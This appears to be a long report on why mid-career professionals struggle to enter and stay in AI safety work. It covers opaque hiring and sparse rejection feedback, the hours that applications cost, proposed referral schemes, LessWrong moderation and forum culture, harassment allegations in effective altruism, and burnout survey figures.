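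Employers could not always define what they wanted. One organisation asked a recruiter to screen candidates for taste, judgment and a unique online presence, with no shared definition of any of these. A candidate with ten years in product development was told to build something to show initiative, but nobody could say what kind of project would count. Another kept rewriting the same experience to emphasise either competence or commitment to the mission, depending on which an organisation seemed to value more. The interviewers' earlier conversations with employers suggest this was sensible, because those employers disagreed about which mattered more. Some prioritised commitment and expected to teach new recruits about the field, while others prioritised competence because they thought anyone willing to apply at the salaries on offer was probably committed already.

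According to gergo, rejected professionals often lack "context", which includes knowing what the organisations do, what risks they worry about and how the field developed. He describes a highly skilled professional who applied to be chief of staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), failed in the first round and could not understand why. After attending an effective altruism conference, this person told him, "Oh, I get it now." He expects context to matter most in field-building, strategy and senior management, and less in operations or hands-on technical research.

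David Kristoffersson, a hiring manager at a small AI safety and governance group, replied that he did not care whether applicants knew the field's jargon, people or events. He wanted them to have thought seriously about AI risk and to understand the main ideas. He said he may be in a minority, because he had deliberately tried to hire from outside. Newcomers cannot tell in advance whether the person reading their application will share his view or expect them to know the vocabulary.

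General advice does not tell newcomers what a particular employer wants. People kept telling Marais to write in public, which shows clear thinking and initiative, but she doubted it was a good use of time for an operations specialist. Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, shared her doubts. He thought applicants should clearly demonstrate success at the work they wanted to do, which usually does not involve writing.

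West also described the employer's side of the problem. He thought that advertising for a "senior" person would keep talented young people from applying, that asking for people who had already done something very similar would narrow the field too much, and that asking for people who believed they could do the job would mainly test their confidence. Asking trusted contacts for names avoided these problems, but it meant that he never hired anyone outside his own circle.

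### Why an application failed

Seven of the people interviewed in 2026 thought better feedback was one of the field's biggest opportunities. Candidates often could not tell whether they lacked a skill, had described their experience badly or had applied at the wrong time. Each problem needs a different response, and only a lack of skill is a reason to spend months studying.

Effective altruism organisations have a similar problem. A 2023 study of people looking for jobs at these organisations, several of whom wanted to work on AI safety, drew on 91 survey responses and 19 interviews. Many interviewees said the lack of useful feedback was their biggest barrier. Employers who replied to requests for feedback tended to send mostly praise, which did not help people with their next application.

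A rejection can be a mistake. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) is one applicant's log of seven applications. SPAR told the applicant that every project had turned them down. Two mentors who had interviewed the applicant then got in touch, surprised at the outcome, and the applicant joined the programme after contacting the organisers. Someone who accepted the rejection would have lost the place. The same applicant received no offer from MATS that season but got offers from Constellation's Astra Fellowship and ERA. Similar programmes may select for different things, so one rejection is weak evidence about an applicant's chances elsewhere.

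Organisations have reasons for giving rejected applicants so little feedback. Individual feedback takes time, and in some countries a careless explanation could expose an employer to a discrimination claim. A manager may be right to reject a candidate who looks strong on paper. One organisation in the 2026 interviews found that applicants with impressive records in operations did badly in work trials, while someone whose background seemed a poorer match did very well. Telling the unsuccessful applicants this would have been uncomfortable, but they would have learned that the problem was their work in the trial and that a better CV would not help.

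### Paying for the attempt

Unpaid volunteering and months of study are easier for people who have savings or a partner with an income. Three of the 2026 interviewees could afford the transition but knew others who could not. In the 2023 interviews, two people did not know how to earn a living from AI safety and kept going only because they already had enough money.

Career grants exist to help people move into the field. Three of the professionals interviewed in 2026 had received a career grant or a paid fellowship. Another interviewee, who had made the move, thought the grants were a good idea but found the process opaque and hard to navigate from the outside. The rating of 2.47 for navigating funding in the Australian and New Zealand survey suggests that this complaint is fairly common. BlueDot took over Coefficient Giving's grants too recently for these interviews and surveys to show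 whether the process has improved.

Karen Maria Alston, a reader of Marais, wondered whether the field was selecting people who could afford a long period of uncertainty over those who could contribute most. One of her mentors was leaving because of family obligations and the need for an income. Marais replied that some selection of this kind might be appropriate, since the field depends on a few donors and its jobs can be insecure too. That would justify choosing people who can live with an insecure job, but it is a weaker reason for choosing people who have savings, because someone who copes well with a one-year contract might still be unable to go six months without pay.

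Seven of the professionals interviewed in 2026 came to feel that continuing to invest in the move was unsustainable. The interviewers don't report how many of the seven then stopped. Alumni of transition programmes also said that meaningful numbers of their fellow participants had decided the field was closed to them and taken their careers elsewhere, but the alumni gave no figures.

Five professionals had started building projects independently, and three more were considering it. Some registered organisations or launched consultancies after months of applications, courses and volunteering. Others found they began to contribute only once they stopped applying for jobs. One interviewee worried that so many new ventures would scatter effort when promising existing projects needed people, but also thought that trying many things at once might be the best strategy, since nobody knows what will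 work.

### The hours behind one vacancy

The 2026 interviewers used an example to show how much time applications take. If 500 people each spend four hours applying for one job, they spend 2,000 hours in total, and 1,996 of those hours, about a year of full-time work, come from people who are not hired. Even if nine in ten applications were generated by AI with almost no effort, the remaining 50 applicants would still spend 200 hours, or five working weeks.

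A first application probably takes about four hours, but someone who reaches the later stages will spend far longer. The applicant in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* spent 22 hours on MATS, including 13 on questions for particular mentors, and 17.5 hours on Astra. SPAR took nine hours, and the other four programmes took between three and four hours each, although the applicant did not finish the process at all of them. The total was 61 hours, with a two-hour coding test that both MATS and Astra accepted counted only once. Applying for jobs can take longer. In *Applying to EA orgs?*, a recruiter reports spending over 100 hours on a search that covered 16 effective altruism organisations, despite having already held four part-time jobs in the movement.

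In the most extreme case from the 2026 interviews, a senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. The process included two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with the organisation's leaders and a work trial. This person would have expected a less demanding process for a more senior post in another industry. Another candidate completed weeks of applications and tests, then found that the final interviewer was not familiar with the earlier submission. The same candidate had encountered application forms that supposedly took half an hour but contained several essay questions.

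The total time spent applying depends as much on the number of applicants per place as on the length of the form. One fellowship estimates that it accepts about 3.5% of applicants and that most applicants need two to four hours to apply. That comes to about 29 applicants and 57 to 114 hours per place, far below the 2,000 hours in the job example. The fellowship has since shortened its form because it recognised that applying took up a significant amount of applicants' time.

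Not all of this time is wasted. People can reuse their answers, and the applicant who kept the log found ERA's interview valuable because it made them think harder about their own views. Some of the hours would otherwise have gone on leisure or another application. Any hiring round for a single job must also reject all but one applicant. But even without creating more jobs, organisers can reduce the time lost by asking for less at the first stage, when most applicants are about to drop out, and by saying plainly who has little chance.

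### Proposed remedies

Most of the proposals concern people whom programmes turn away. In 2026 a rejected fellowship applicant collected rejection letters from some 20 organisations, with help from colleagues, and used Anthropic's model Claude to find common features. The resulting analysis divides rejected applicants into four groups:

- Near misses lost out only for lack of places.
- People who need upskilling should take a more introductory course or fellowship first.
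- Long shots might not be a good fit even with more training.
- People in the wrong stream have applied, for example, to a technical programme when governance would suit them better.

The analysis excludes people who cannot take part because of visas, money or timing, since these barriers are unrelated to ability. Many organisations send everyone the same rejection letter. Almost all invite applicants to apply again, which is good advice for those who narrowly missed a place but not for those who applied to the wrong stream. Nearly half recommend BlueDot's courses, but many applicants to advanced fellowships will have taken them already and can feel they are being told to start over.

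A few organisations do much more for the applicants they reject. ML4Good has seven versions of its rejection letter, including one that encourages overqualified applicants to apply as teachers. MATS sends different letters at different stages, and one applicant who reached the third round received long feedback on a work test, much of it written by a language model. The mentoring programme MARS sends more information roughly a month after a rejection. Horizon's career accelerator, a policy programme, invites its best unsuccessful applicants to a workshop in Washington, pays their expenses and puts them on lists for employers.

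Żurek suggests that programmes at least tell near misses that they met the standard and give them a list of similar programmes. The rejection-letter analysis proposes that one programme refer its near misses directly to another. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests letting near misses skip the other programme's first round. A MATS fellow who had been rejected by several programmes proposed that fellowships write a reference for any applicant they call impressive, covering strengths, weaknesses and the reason for the rejection. Fellowships unwilling to write a reference would have to stop calling the applicant impressive, and the references would save the next programme time.

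Referral depends on programmes trusting each other's judgment. The rejection-letter analysis questions whether they do, and whether busy hiring managers would find time to make referrals. Programmes may also struggle to tell from an application where else someone would fit, because people tailor their answers to each programme. Each fellowship would also benefit from the others' references without writing any itself, so the MATS fellow thought only the biggest programmes could get the practice started.

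A shared list of promising candidates would avoid repeating some of this work. Many application forms already ask for permission to pass details to other employers, and someone is building such a database, though it is not yet publicly available. Data-protection law may limit what it can hold. A poorly designed list could also do harm, because one programme's mistaken judgment would follow an applicant to all the others. This risk is smaller if the list contains only recommendations and no reasons for rejections.

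A recognised test could help experienced applicants who do not know what to demonstrate. One of the 2026 interviewees pointed to the Presidential Management Fellowship, a former US government scheme that gave graduates in any subject a single national assessment. Those who passed could apply to any federal agency for a two-year paid post. AI safety's many separate employers would first have to agree on what to test. Short contracts would need less agreement. Mark Aiken, another reader of Marais, suggested hiring outsiders for defined jobs such as writing a communications strategy or improving recruitment. The employer would get useful work, and both sides would find out whether they suited each other. Marais is considering a service to connect freelancers with AI safety organisations.

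Nobody has shown that any of these measures raises retention. The rejection-letter analysis compares what the letters contain and has no data on what recipients did next. One recruiter who sent general guidance to unsuccessful candidates for a field-building job reported that several were grateful, but that does not show that any of them stayed in the field. A programme could easily test better letters by sending a detailed letter to a random half of the applicants it narrowly rejected and its usual letter to the rest, then checking a year later how many in each group were still applying or working in AI safety.

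An honest letter might lead some long shots to stop applying. That would save them months of effort but lower the retention rate, so retention would be the wrong measure for this group. Better information is most likely to keep someone the field would want when it goes to near misses, provided another programme or employer has room for them.

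## What an unwelcoming culture means here, and the evidence for it

Clearer rejection letters and shared lists help newcomers who still want to join AI safety, but they do little for those who have concluded that people in the field do not want them.

People who call the field unfriendly may mean any of five things: blunt criticism of ideas, claims that people below some level of ability shouldn't try, insider vocabulary and manners, distrust of academia and outside professions, or misconduct such as harassment. Here, "unwelcoming" covers only treatment unrelated to the quality of a person's work. That always includes harassment but usually excludes blunt criticism, which is about the work. Whether the other three count depends on the case.

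Most of the evidence comes from journalists' interviews and from posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. People chose to write those posts, so the posts cannot show how common an experience is. Many are also about effective altruism or LessWrong in general, and someone can work in AI safety without taking part in either.

### Blunt criticism of ideas

In *Why am I getting downvoted on Lesswrong*, a newcomer describes about four months of posting on the forum. They had read the recommended guides for beginners, but other users voted their contributions down until they could no longer take part, and nobody explained why. They wondered whether not coming from academia mattered. *Visionary arrogance and a criticism of LessWrong voting* (2025) makes a similar complaint about posts that sometimes took hours to write and received nothing but a couple of downvotes. A negative score also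 seemed to make a post less prominent, which would leave fewer readers to explain what was wrong with it.

Both writers objected to silence more than to bluntness. A harsh comment would at least have told them what to fix.

Another newcomer had argued in several essays that economic competition makes it impossible to align advanced AI, and asked why the essays had received downvotes but no counter-arguments. An established user thought the essays looked coherent and probably correct, and guessed that voters had dismissed them as political without considering whether it made sense to discourage the author. But this user had not read the essays properly either, because the argument seemed familiar. The newcomer said they would leave the forum.

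A LessWrong moderator has said that downvoted newcomers were not a great worry, because the moderators watched for low-scoring comments and found few from new users. The complaint they heard most was about overly critical comments, most of which came from users with low or middling karma (points earned from other users' votes). If that is right, much of the harshness comes from people who are not well established.

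Accurate criticism in a cold tone is harder to classify. Suppose a newcomer's first post proposes a way to make AI safe, the proposal fails for a well-known reason, and an experienced researcher correctly explains why in two curt sentences. The content of the reply is not unwelcoming, because it concerns the quality of the work, and it teaches the newcomer something that polite encouragement would not. If the newcomer gives up, the field may have lost someone capable, but not because its culture was unwelcoming.

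The tone is harder to judge. One test is whether a well-known member would have received the same two sentences for the same proposal. LessWrong's moderators have acknowledged that established users might be read more charitably when their writing is hard to follow. This can be fair, since a record of good posts is a reason to reread a confusing one, but not if the extra patience comes from friendship. The reply would also be unwelcoming if the researcher added that the newcomer was not cut out for the field, because one poor post is very little evidence about a person.

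### Ability thresholds

Some newcomers hear that they are not cut out for AI safety work. A student who had taken alignment seriously for about a year, and was dropping out of Stanford to work on it, wrote *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* (2022) in response to a post about "buying time", meaning efforts to delay dangerous AI. The student took that post as advice to stay in alignment research only if one's ability exceeded some threshold, and otherwise to do something else.

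The student objected that people improve, and that nobody can predict with much confidence after one year how good a researcher someone will become. The student thought that effective altruists and rationalists treat ability as fixed and easy to measure, and constantly hint that people are not good enough and never will be. The student suspected that this contributed to burnout in the Bay Area, but had no idea whether burnout was worse there than elsewhere.

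One commenter reported that at a workshop in 2015, a senior member of the community told them they were probably not smart enough for alignment, mainly because they had avoided mathematics at school. By then the commenter had been studying mathematics and computer science for about two hours a day for almost seven months. Other senior people encouraged them to continue, and in 2017 the person who had discouraged them admitted to having been wrong. The commenter added that they had not yet done much impressive research. Their account shows that people in the field do make such judgments on little evidence, but it cannot show how often the judgments are wrong, because anyone who believed one and left was unlikely to be reading the thread.

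A former alignment researcher took the opposite view and wished someone had told them to give up sooner. They now had a relaxed, well-paid job in machine learning, and thought that drawing too many people into AI safety would make more people suffer as they had. They also wanted career advice written for the reader's benefit, and felt the existing advice was partly meant to serve the movement.

Other commenters defended thresholds in principle. One pointed out that medicine filters people at every stage, from organic chemistry to the internship, and that bad alignment work can do harm. Another argued that filtering for exceptional people makes sense if nobody knows how to train them and they produce most of the value. By that reasoning, the field should search for outliers if an exceptional researcher is worth a thousand good ones, but train more good researchers if the ratio is only three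 to one. Nobody in the thread had measured either condition. The commenter from the 2015 workshop accepted that filtering matters, but said people were less open about saying "you might not be smart enough" in every other community they had belonged to, including very selective ones. They thought the remark led too many people to rule themselves out.

One participant in the thread believed that people acquire skills at very different rates, and that some will struggle with research for so long that they should choose another career. To show how hard the work is, this person cited a claim by the alignment researcher John Wentworth that people have about five years' worth of bad ideas to get through before they start having possibly good ones. But the claim also weakens the case for early thresholds, because if nearly everyone's ideas are bad for five years, judging people after one year is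 a poor way to predict who would have become good.

Someone also defended the earlier post that the student had criticized, pointing out that it had not told weak researchers to stop working on alignment and had suggested, among other things, that they work on clear demonstrations of alignment failures. Another critic said the student's complaint contained more assertion than argument, and the student agreed. A commenter in Germany had never noticed any explicit talk of thresholds and thought this might be because they were far from the Bay Area, so the problem may be concentrated there.

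Saying that someone's last three projects were weak judges their work, but saying that they lack the mind for research because they skipped competition mathematics at school is a guess about work they have not done yet. A capable person can reasonably take such a guess as a sign that they are unwanted.

### Insider vocabulary and LessWrong's rules for new users

Readers of LessWrong expect one another to know certain ideas by name. The *New User's Guide to LessWrong* gives the example of "conservation of expected evidence", the principle that if seeing something would make you more confident of a belief, not seeing it should make you less confident. Many of these ideas come from the Sequences, a collection of essays that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote between 2006 and 2009. The site's lead moderator, who wrote the guide, compares this expectation to the one at a mathematics conference, where everyone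 assumes that everyone else knows calculus. The comparison is only partly fair, because mathematicians everywhere learn calculus under that name, while a statistician may know the principle behind "conservation of expected evidence" well without ever having met the phrase.

Some of the vocabulary has nothing to do with reasoning. In the replies to the student's 2022 post, users discussing whether the community resembled a cult used "phyg", a simple letter-substitution code, in place of "cult". Users had adopted the code about a decade earlier to stop search engines from linking the site with cults. One commenter regretted this, arguing that a secret word for "cult" looks more cultish than a few search results. Knowing the community's manners also matters outside the forum, because some employers screen applicants for familiarity with the community.

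LessWrong tightened its rules for newcomers in 2023, when growing public interest in AI brought many more people to the site. In April the moderator Raemon announced in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* that new users would need somewhere between 1 and 10 karma points before they could vote. Their comments would stay hidden until a moderator approved them. Raemon also proposed limiting users by default to one comment a day and one post a week, and loosening the limits as other people upvoted their contributions.

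The moderators planned to be strictest about posts on AI. Raemon recommended that anyone whose post fell short spend about 16 hours on background reading and four hours thinking hard about a single sub-question before trying again. He was "basically happy" to lose people who seemed confused and would not put in those 20 hours.

He mainly argued that original contributions to AI safety are difficult and take a good deal of intelligence and dedication. Newcomers often turn to governance or community-building because these look easier, but they need to understand the field for that work too. Another moderator argued that a large community can explain the basics to a few newcomers, but that more advanced discussion becomes impossible if half the posts ignore what members have already worked out. By one moderator's account, the original LessWrong declined largely because experienced users drifted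 away, and they left faster as the quality of the site fell. The moderators were therefore also trying to keep capable existing members from leaving.

The announcement drew 185 comments, according to LessWrong's *LW Moderation* page. In one, a user who was also an academic pointed out that many newcomers lack the site's canon but know other relevant things, and that a high bar would deter them. This user thought academics and LessWrong members each condemned the other's barriers as elitist and defended their own as quality control. Another user proposed testing the rate limits before adopting them, by applying them retrospectively to people who had joined in the previous three or four years and become good contributors. If the limits would have blocked those people's early comments, this user said, the moderators should drop them. Raemon conceded that limits would make some people "bounce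 off" but thought the growing number of mediocre comments was worse.

Soon afterwards the moderators began to publish nearly everything they rejected, usually with a reason. In *[New] Rejected Content Section*, they told newcomers to be less afraid of posting, because the worst outcome was now feedback from a moderator rather than many downvotes. The standard reasons for rejection included introductory-level AI content, ignorance of earlier discussion and an unclear opening. A user who looked through the rejected posts found a Chinese-language article on an English-language site, long mediocre stories about AI and an author who heard voices at night, and gained respect for the moderators. Anyone can therefore check the rejected posts for good ones, although few people are likely to read enough to find any.

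LessWrong moderators still review new users' first submissions in 2026. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, from March 2026, keeps the same quality bar for new users but tightens enforcement of the rules on AI-written text. Text that a language model wrote or heavily edited must go in a labelled block, and the site automatically rejects a post if its detection software flags text outside those blocks. Moderators will probably not approve a newcomer's post that consists mostly of such blocks. An earlier version of the policy, *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, barred first-time writers from submitting any AI-written text. In a discussion of the new rules, a moderator compared a first post to a job application.

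Newcomers can avoid most of this by starting in an open thread, a general discussion page where the bar is much lower. The guide also assures them that moderators will give feedback if a first submission falls short, but they get no such promise later on. By 2024 the moderators were limiting how often some users could post. One moderator wrote in a discussion of those limits, "You do not by default have the right to be here", and said he could not take on the burden of explaining his decisions to everyone he did not want on the site. The two writers who complained of silent downvotes had both passed the first review, so better feedback at that stage would not have helped them.

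Plenty of people find work in AI safety without posting on LessWrong, so being rejected by the forum is not the same as being rejected by the field. Rejection there matters most to newcomers who have no university, employer or mentor and who turn to the forum because experienced researchers read it.

### Distrust of academia and outside professions

Academics and AI safety researchers have long been wary of each other. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that academics used to be as wary of people in alignment as of a stranger trying to convert them to a religion. Some specialists in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the inner workings of AI models, ignore mainstream conferences and so reinvent methods. David Krueger has written that some unsupported claims on LessWrong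 lead established academics to place its users on "mount stupid", the point at which people know very little but feel very sure of it.

Safety researchers work outside journals mostly for practical reasons. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may see writing papers as a waste of time. Peer review in computer science also has serious faults. Reviewing is unpaid and tedious, and so many reviewers had ChatGPT do it for them that ICML, a leading conference, expanded its ethics policy to condemn the practice.

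In 2023 Krueger listed the three most common answers he had received when he asked researchers outside academia why they did not publish in the usual places. They said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, or that they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it. Only the first answer shows a lack of interest in outsiders. The other two describe people who have never learned academic habits and see little reason to start.

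An outsider can have trouble getting in even if nobody distrusts them. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently chosen people for a new team, told Transformer it was much easier to take someone he already knew, because a stranger was "literally a random person from the internet" whom he would have to vet. This preference saves time, but it puts capable strangers at a disadvantage unrelated to their work. One commenter on the student's 2022 post made a similar point about whole disciplines, doubting that the field had ever properly tested what first-rate philosophers, psychologists or specialists in animal behaviour could contribute if they thought seriously about alignment.

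Several readers of Transformer thought the criticism was unfair or a few years out of date. One wrote that before ChatGPT, programmes recruited mainly among rationalists and effective altruists because most of the interested people were there, but that BlueDot Impact now pays for advertisements on LinkedIn. Another mentioned a conference for academics run by the UK's AI Security Institute and a £15m grant scheme that could fund only half the projects its organisers wanted to support, and said that most MATS fellows publish at a main conference. A third defended insularity as necessary for excellence in any fast-moving field. But someone who runs an AI safety programme agreed with the criticism and thought the field spent too little time checking its assumptions.

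The replies make a good case that recruitment has widened. They are less relevant to Altair's point, because someone who arrives through a LinkedIn advertisement is still a stranger to whoever is choosing a team.

### Harassment and other misconduct

In February 2023 TIME reported allegations by seven women connected to effective altruism, ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. The magazine interviewed more than 30 current and former effective altruists and people who lived among them. Its reporters corroborated the women's accounts with other people involved, friends the women had told soon afterwards, and documents and screenshots from the time. Much of the alleged misconduct took place in the Bay Area.

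Several of the accounts concern women at the start of their careers and men with influence over jobs. One woman flew to Britain for a job interview arranged by an influential man whose role included steering promising students towards sought-after posts. He expected her to stay at his home and, she said, made a sexual remark to her when she arrived. Another woman was a student starting out in AI research when a prominent man in the field, nearly twice her age, argued over dinner that sexual relationships between older men and very young women were a good way to pass on knowledge. Many of the women asked for anonymity because so few people and organisations control the best opportunities.

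The women blamed the movement's large male majority, the overlap between its members' work and private lives, and pressure to join polyamorous relationships. Several found the community's response as upsetting as the misconduct. One woman wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the culture was hostile to women. She took the post down after one commenter called it "bigoted" against polyamorous people and another thought it was "net-negative for solving the problem".

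Bloomberg published similar allegations about Bay Area rationalists the following month. *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg* quotes a passage in which a woman recalls that when she asked about stories of sexual misconduct by male leaders, her peers dismissed them as minor flaws compared with the threat of an AI apocalypse. She later dated an AI researcher in the community, accused him of sexual misconduct and reported him to the San Francisco police.

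The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement, has a community health team that handles complaints. The employee responsible for them told TIME that she had received about 20 a year for seven years, or roughly 140 in all, ranging from uncomfortable comments to serious allegations. She accepted that people had been treated badly but questioned whether effective altruism was the cause, because misconduct happens throughout society and some of the accused had little to do with the movement. Nobody keeps a list of the movement's members, so the rate of complaints can't be calculated or compared with the rate elsewhere. When deciding how to respond to a complaint, she weighed the harm to the accused if it was false against the harm to others if it was true, and she preferred to impose restrictions privately.

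In *CEA's response to sexual harassment*, an employee of the charity alleges that a colleague wrote a document discussing her rape and that it remained in circulation. She says that when she told the community health team, CEA instructed the team to stay out of a personnel matter, and that she then heard nothing for nine months. This is one side of a dispute with her employer. If her account is accurate, the team that newcomers are supposed to turn to could not act on a complaint about CEA itself.

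Other women have described how such conduct changed their view of the movement. In *I'm a 22-year-old woman involved in Effective Altruism*, the writer recalls becoming sceptical and then sad at how people behaved, and wishing she could recommend the movement without a list of disclaimers. A woman who replied had seen most of her female friends go through a similar period of anger about the treatment of women, and did not think it was unique to effective altruism. *On sexism in the effective altruism community* describes a university student who tweeted that a man had made a pass at her at a meetup and received many hostile replies. The writer blamed herself for unwanted advances for years before deciding that the men did not care what she wanted.

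CEA's community health team set out to collect better data. In *Plans for investigating and improving the experience of women, non-binary and trans* people in the movement, it said it was open to finding that things were really bad or that they were not. Moss (*Announcing Surveys on Community Health, Causes, and Harassment*, December 2023) invited effective altruists to take a separate survey on harassment and gender, which the team had requested. Such a survey could estimate how common harassment is, provided that people who have left the movement also answer.

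General surveys offer only indirect evidence. In a 2024 survey of effective altruists, men rated their satisfaction with the community at 7.24 out of ten on average, and everyone else rated it at 6.88. The gap is small, but too large to be chance. Women made up 26.3% of respondents, down from 29.3% in 2022. Men made up a smaller share of recent joiners than of people who had joined long ago, which could mean that more women are joining or that women leave sooner than men.

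The allegations concern a minority of people in these communities, and many of the accused may have had no connection to AI safety. But a newcomer who depends on a few influential people for a job has good reason to care how those people behave and what happens to people who complain.

### Satisfaction surveys and newcomers who felt welcome

Most effective altruists who answer surveys are fairly satisfied with their community. Reported satisfaction was lowest after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been the movement's best-known donor.

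| Group | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|
| All respondents, 2020 | 7.26 |
| All respondents, 2022 | 7.16 |
| Those who answered after FTX collapsed, 2022 | 6.95 |
| All respondents, 2023–24 | 6.77 |
| People who joined before 2010, surveyed in 2024 | 6.25 |
| People who joined in 2024, surveyed in 2024 | 7.55 |

The last row is the best evidence against the view that newcomers meet a hostile culture. People in their first year scored more than a point higher than veterans on satisfaction. Some of that is probably early enthusiasm, and a person who came to one meeting and disliked it would not have filled in the survey. *EA Survey 2022* similarly notes that much less satisfied people may have left the community before they could be asked. One reader of the 2023–24 results from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, was unimpressed by the score of 6.77, because fewer than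 40% of respondents had given 8 or more to a community they had chosen to join.

These figures cover all of effective altruism and do not separate out people in AI safety. The evidence on AI safety is anecdotal, but some of it is positive. Several newcomers in the psychologist's 2023 interviews had found people willing to guide them. In LessWrong's *Open Thread Summer 2026* (2026), a practising behaviour analyst who had read effective altruist forums for years introduced themselves enthusiastically and wanted to join the discussion of AI risk. Their partner already worked in the field, an advantage most outsiders lack. Even the commenter who was told in 2015 that they were not smart enough stayed, because other senior people encouraged them.

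### First events for experienced professionals

Some field-builders now want to give mid-career entrants a different first experience of the field. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* (2026) argues that fellowships suit people at the start of their careers. An established professional would have to leave a job and take a large pay cut for three months, with no promise of work at the end. Its author thinks such people already have the communications, operations and management skills the field needs, and could learn enough about AI safety from perhaps a week's reading and a weekend workshop.

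The model is an event called Praxis. Its organisers looked up the most successful competitive debaters of the past decade and invited them without an application process. The debaters did reading in advance, then spent two days in talks and discussions with people from the field. Afterwards the organisers helped interested debaters apply for programmes and jobs. The author would like to see similar events for mathematicians, physicists and communications professionals, followed by career grants and introductions to possible co-founders.

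The advice on content is that a workshop should cover several subjects rather than one in depth, because different risks persuade different people. These subjects could include loss of control over AI, misuse, AI-assisted biological attacks and economic effects. Someone who is bored by technical alignment and hears about nothing else will leave uninterested in the whole field. Organisers should also leave out the field's factions and their disagreements, which participants who want to continue can learn about later.

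This approach avoids several of the barriers described above. Inviting people because of their record shows them that the field values what they have already done, and a programme without the camps requires little insider vocabulary. The approach would not protect anyone from misconduct, however. Direct invitations also favour people whose achievements are easy to look up, such as champion debaters, over people who may have no public record, such as very good operations managers.

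A sceptical reader agreed that a short event should mainly try to spark interest, but doubted that a weekend was enough preparation for most roles. An operations specialist might manage with the basics, the reader thought, but others would usually need guidance to gain more than a shallow understanding of the field's different perspectives. The reader also thought that some of the difficulty of getting in was useful because it tests commitment, though family duties can stop even committed people. If the reader is right about guidance, leaving out the camps only postpones the problem, because participants will meet the same arguments and vocabulary when they apply for jobs and will need someone to explain them then.

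## Strain and insecure work after entry

Newcomers who find a role in AI safety may still leave within months. Suppose a woman finishes a residency in August, starts at a safety non-profit in September and resigns from exhaustion the following March. A December survey of the residency's alumni would count her as a successful placement. She might instead have left because she had a poor manager, because her partner never settled in the new city, or because her six-month contract ended with nothing to follow it.

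### The 2026 wellbeing survey

The main figures on strain come from a survey that Spencer Greenberg, founder of the psychology website Clearer Thinking, described on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026. Rodriguez (2026), who interviewed him, puts the sample at about 80 people working on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and other causes. About 60 to 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some respondents stopped partway through. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. They were given a list of psychological problems and chose the ones they faced in their work.

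| Problem | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough for one's position) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Relationship difficulties | 28% |
| Fear of death (their own or other people's) | 22% |

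The median respondent chose six problems. Very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder, but 52% said their problems hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

Clearer Thinking recruited respondents through an open invitation on the Effective Altruism Forum to a survey about the psychological challenges of high-impact work, so people with such challenges had more reason to respond. The invitation covered AI safety, climate change, global health and several other causes, and the percentages combine them all. Even in a random sample of 80, chance alone could shift most of these figures by about ten percentage points in either direction.

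The 45% is not an attrition rate, because it combines people who considered leaving with people who considered cutting back, which might mean only giving up weekend work. It also includes both people who had the thought during one bad week and people who were preparing to resign. The invitation was open to people who had already left such work, so a few respondents may have done so. Responses were anonymous, so nobody can check how many of the others left later.

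Strain can reduce the field's output even if everyone stays. One writer asked Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to estimate the loss. Its estimate was 6–7% of the AI safety workforce's output, with a likely range of 3% to 13%. In a field of 3,000 people, a 6–7% loss would equal the output of about 200 full-time workers. The estimate is rough, and the writer suspected the true loss was larger.

Some people find that the work improves their mental health. A couple of Greenberg's respondents complained that the form had no option for this, and others said they became less anxious once they started doing something about the problem. *Positive effects of EA on mental health*, by members of the Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team, cites the much larger EA Survey of 2022, in which most respondents said their involvement in effective altruism had a neutral or positive effect on their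 mental health. That survey probably missed many people who had left because of bad experiences. Its result is also compatible with Greenberg's, because someone can feel guilty and overworked and still be happier than before they joined.

### A summer at Constellation

The Generator Residency is a three-month programme for generalists in Berkeley. According to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*, its first cohort had 27 residents, whose projects included workshops for experienced professionals and a shared directory of talent. A field-builder who spent that summer at Constellation through the residency saw a fair amount of burnout. Some residents felt isolated, and others had periods when the rest of their lives was clearly going badly.

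The participant who burned out quickly and moved back towards a conventional career was one of these residents. This person had arrived with good connections in the field and was fairly sure about making a major life change to work in it. The burnout seemed to have causes beyond workload. The resident already had trouble separating work from private life, and the Bay Area made this harder. People there talk about AI safety over lunch, go home to housemates who work on AI and hear about it again at evening events. Greenberg, who lives in New York, was sometimes shocked on visits to the Bay Area that he could not have a single conversation about anything else.

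The field-builder also benefited from this closeness, which makes collaboration easier and an unusual career less lonely. Distance has its own drawbacks, and about two-thirds of respondents to the Australian and New Zealand survey felt lonely at least sometimes. Friendships within the field may keep people in it. In Benjamin Todd's estimates for effective altruism, the most socially integrated members were among the least likely to drop out. But a person whose friends and housemates all work in AI safety has few places to recover from a bad month at work, and may lose much of their social life if they resign.

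Several residents were surprised by basic problems in working with more senior people. Expectations were not always clear, communication could be poor, and people sometimes forgot tasks that were not urgent. The field-builder noticed that some people who handled emergencies very well were much less reliable at ordinary follow-up. A field whose members see everything as urgent may reward skill in emergencies and neglect follow-up. Mid-career entrants are especially likely to notice these problems, because many have worked in well-run organisations.

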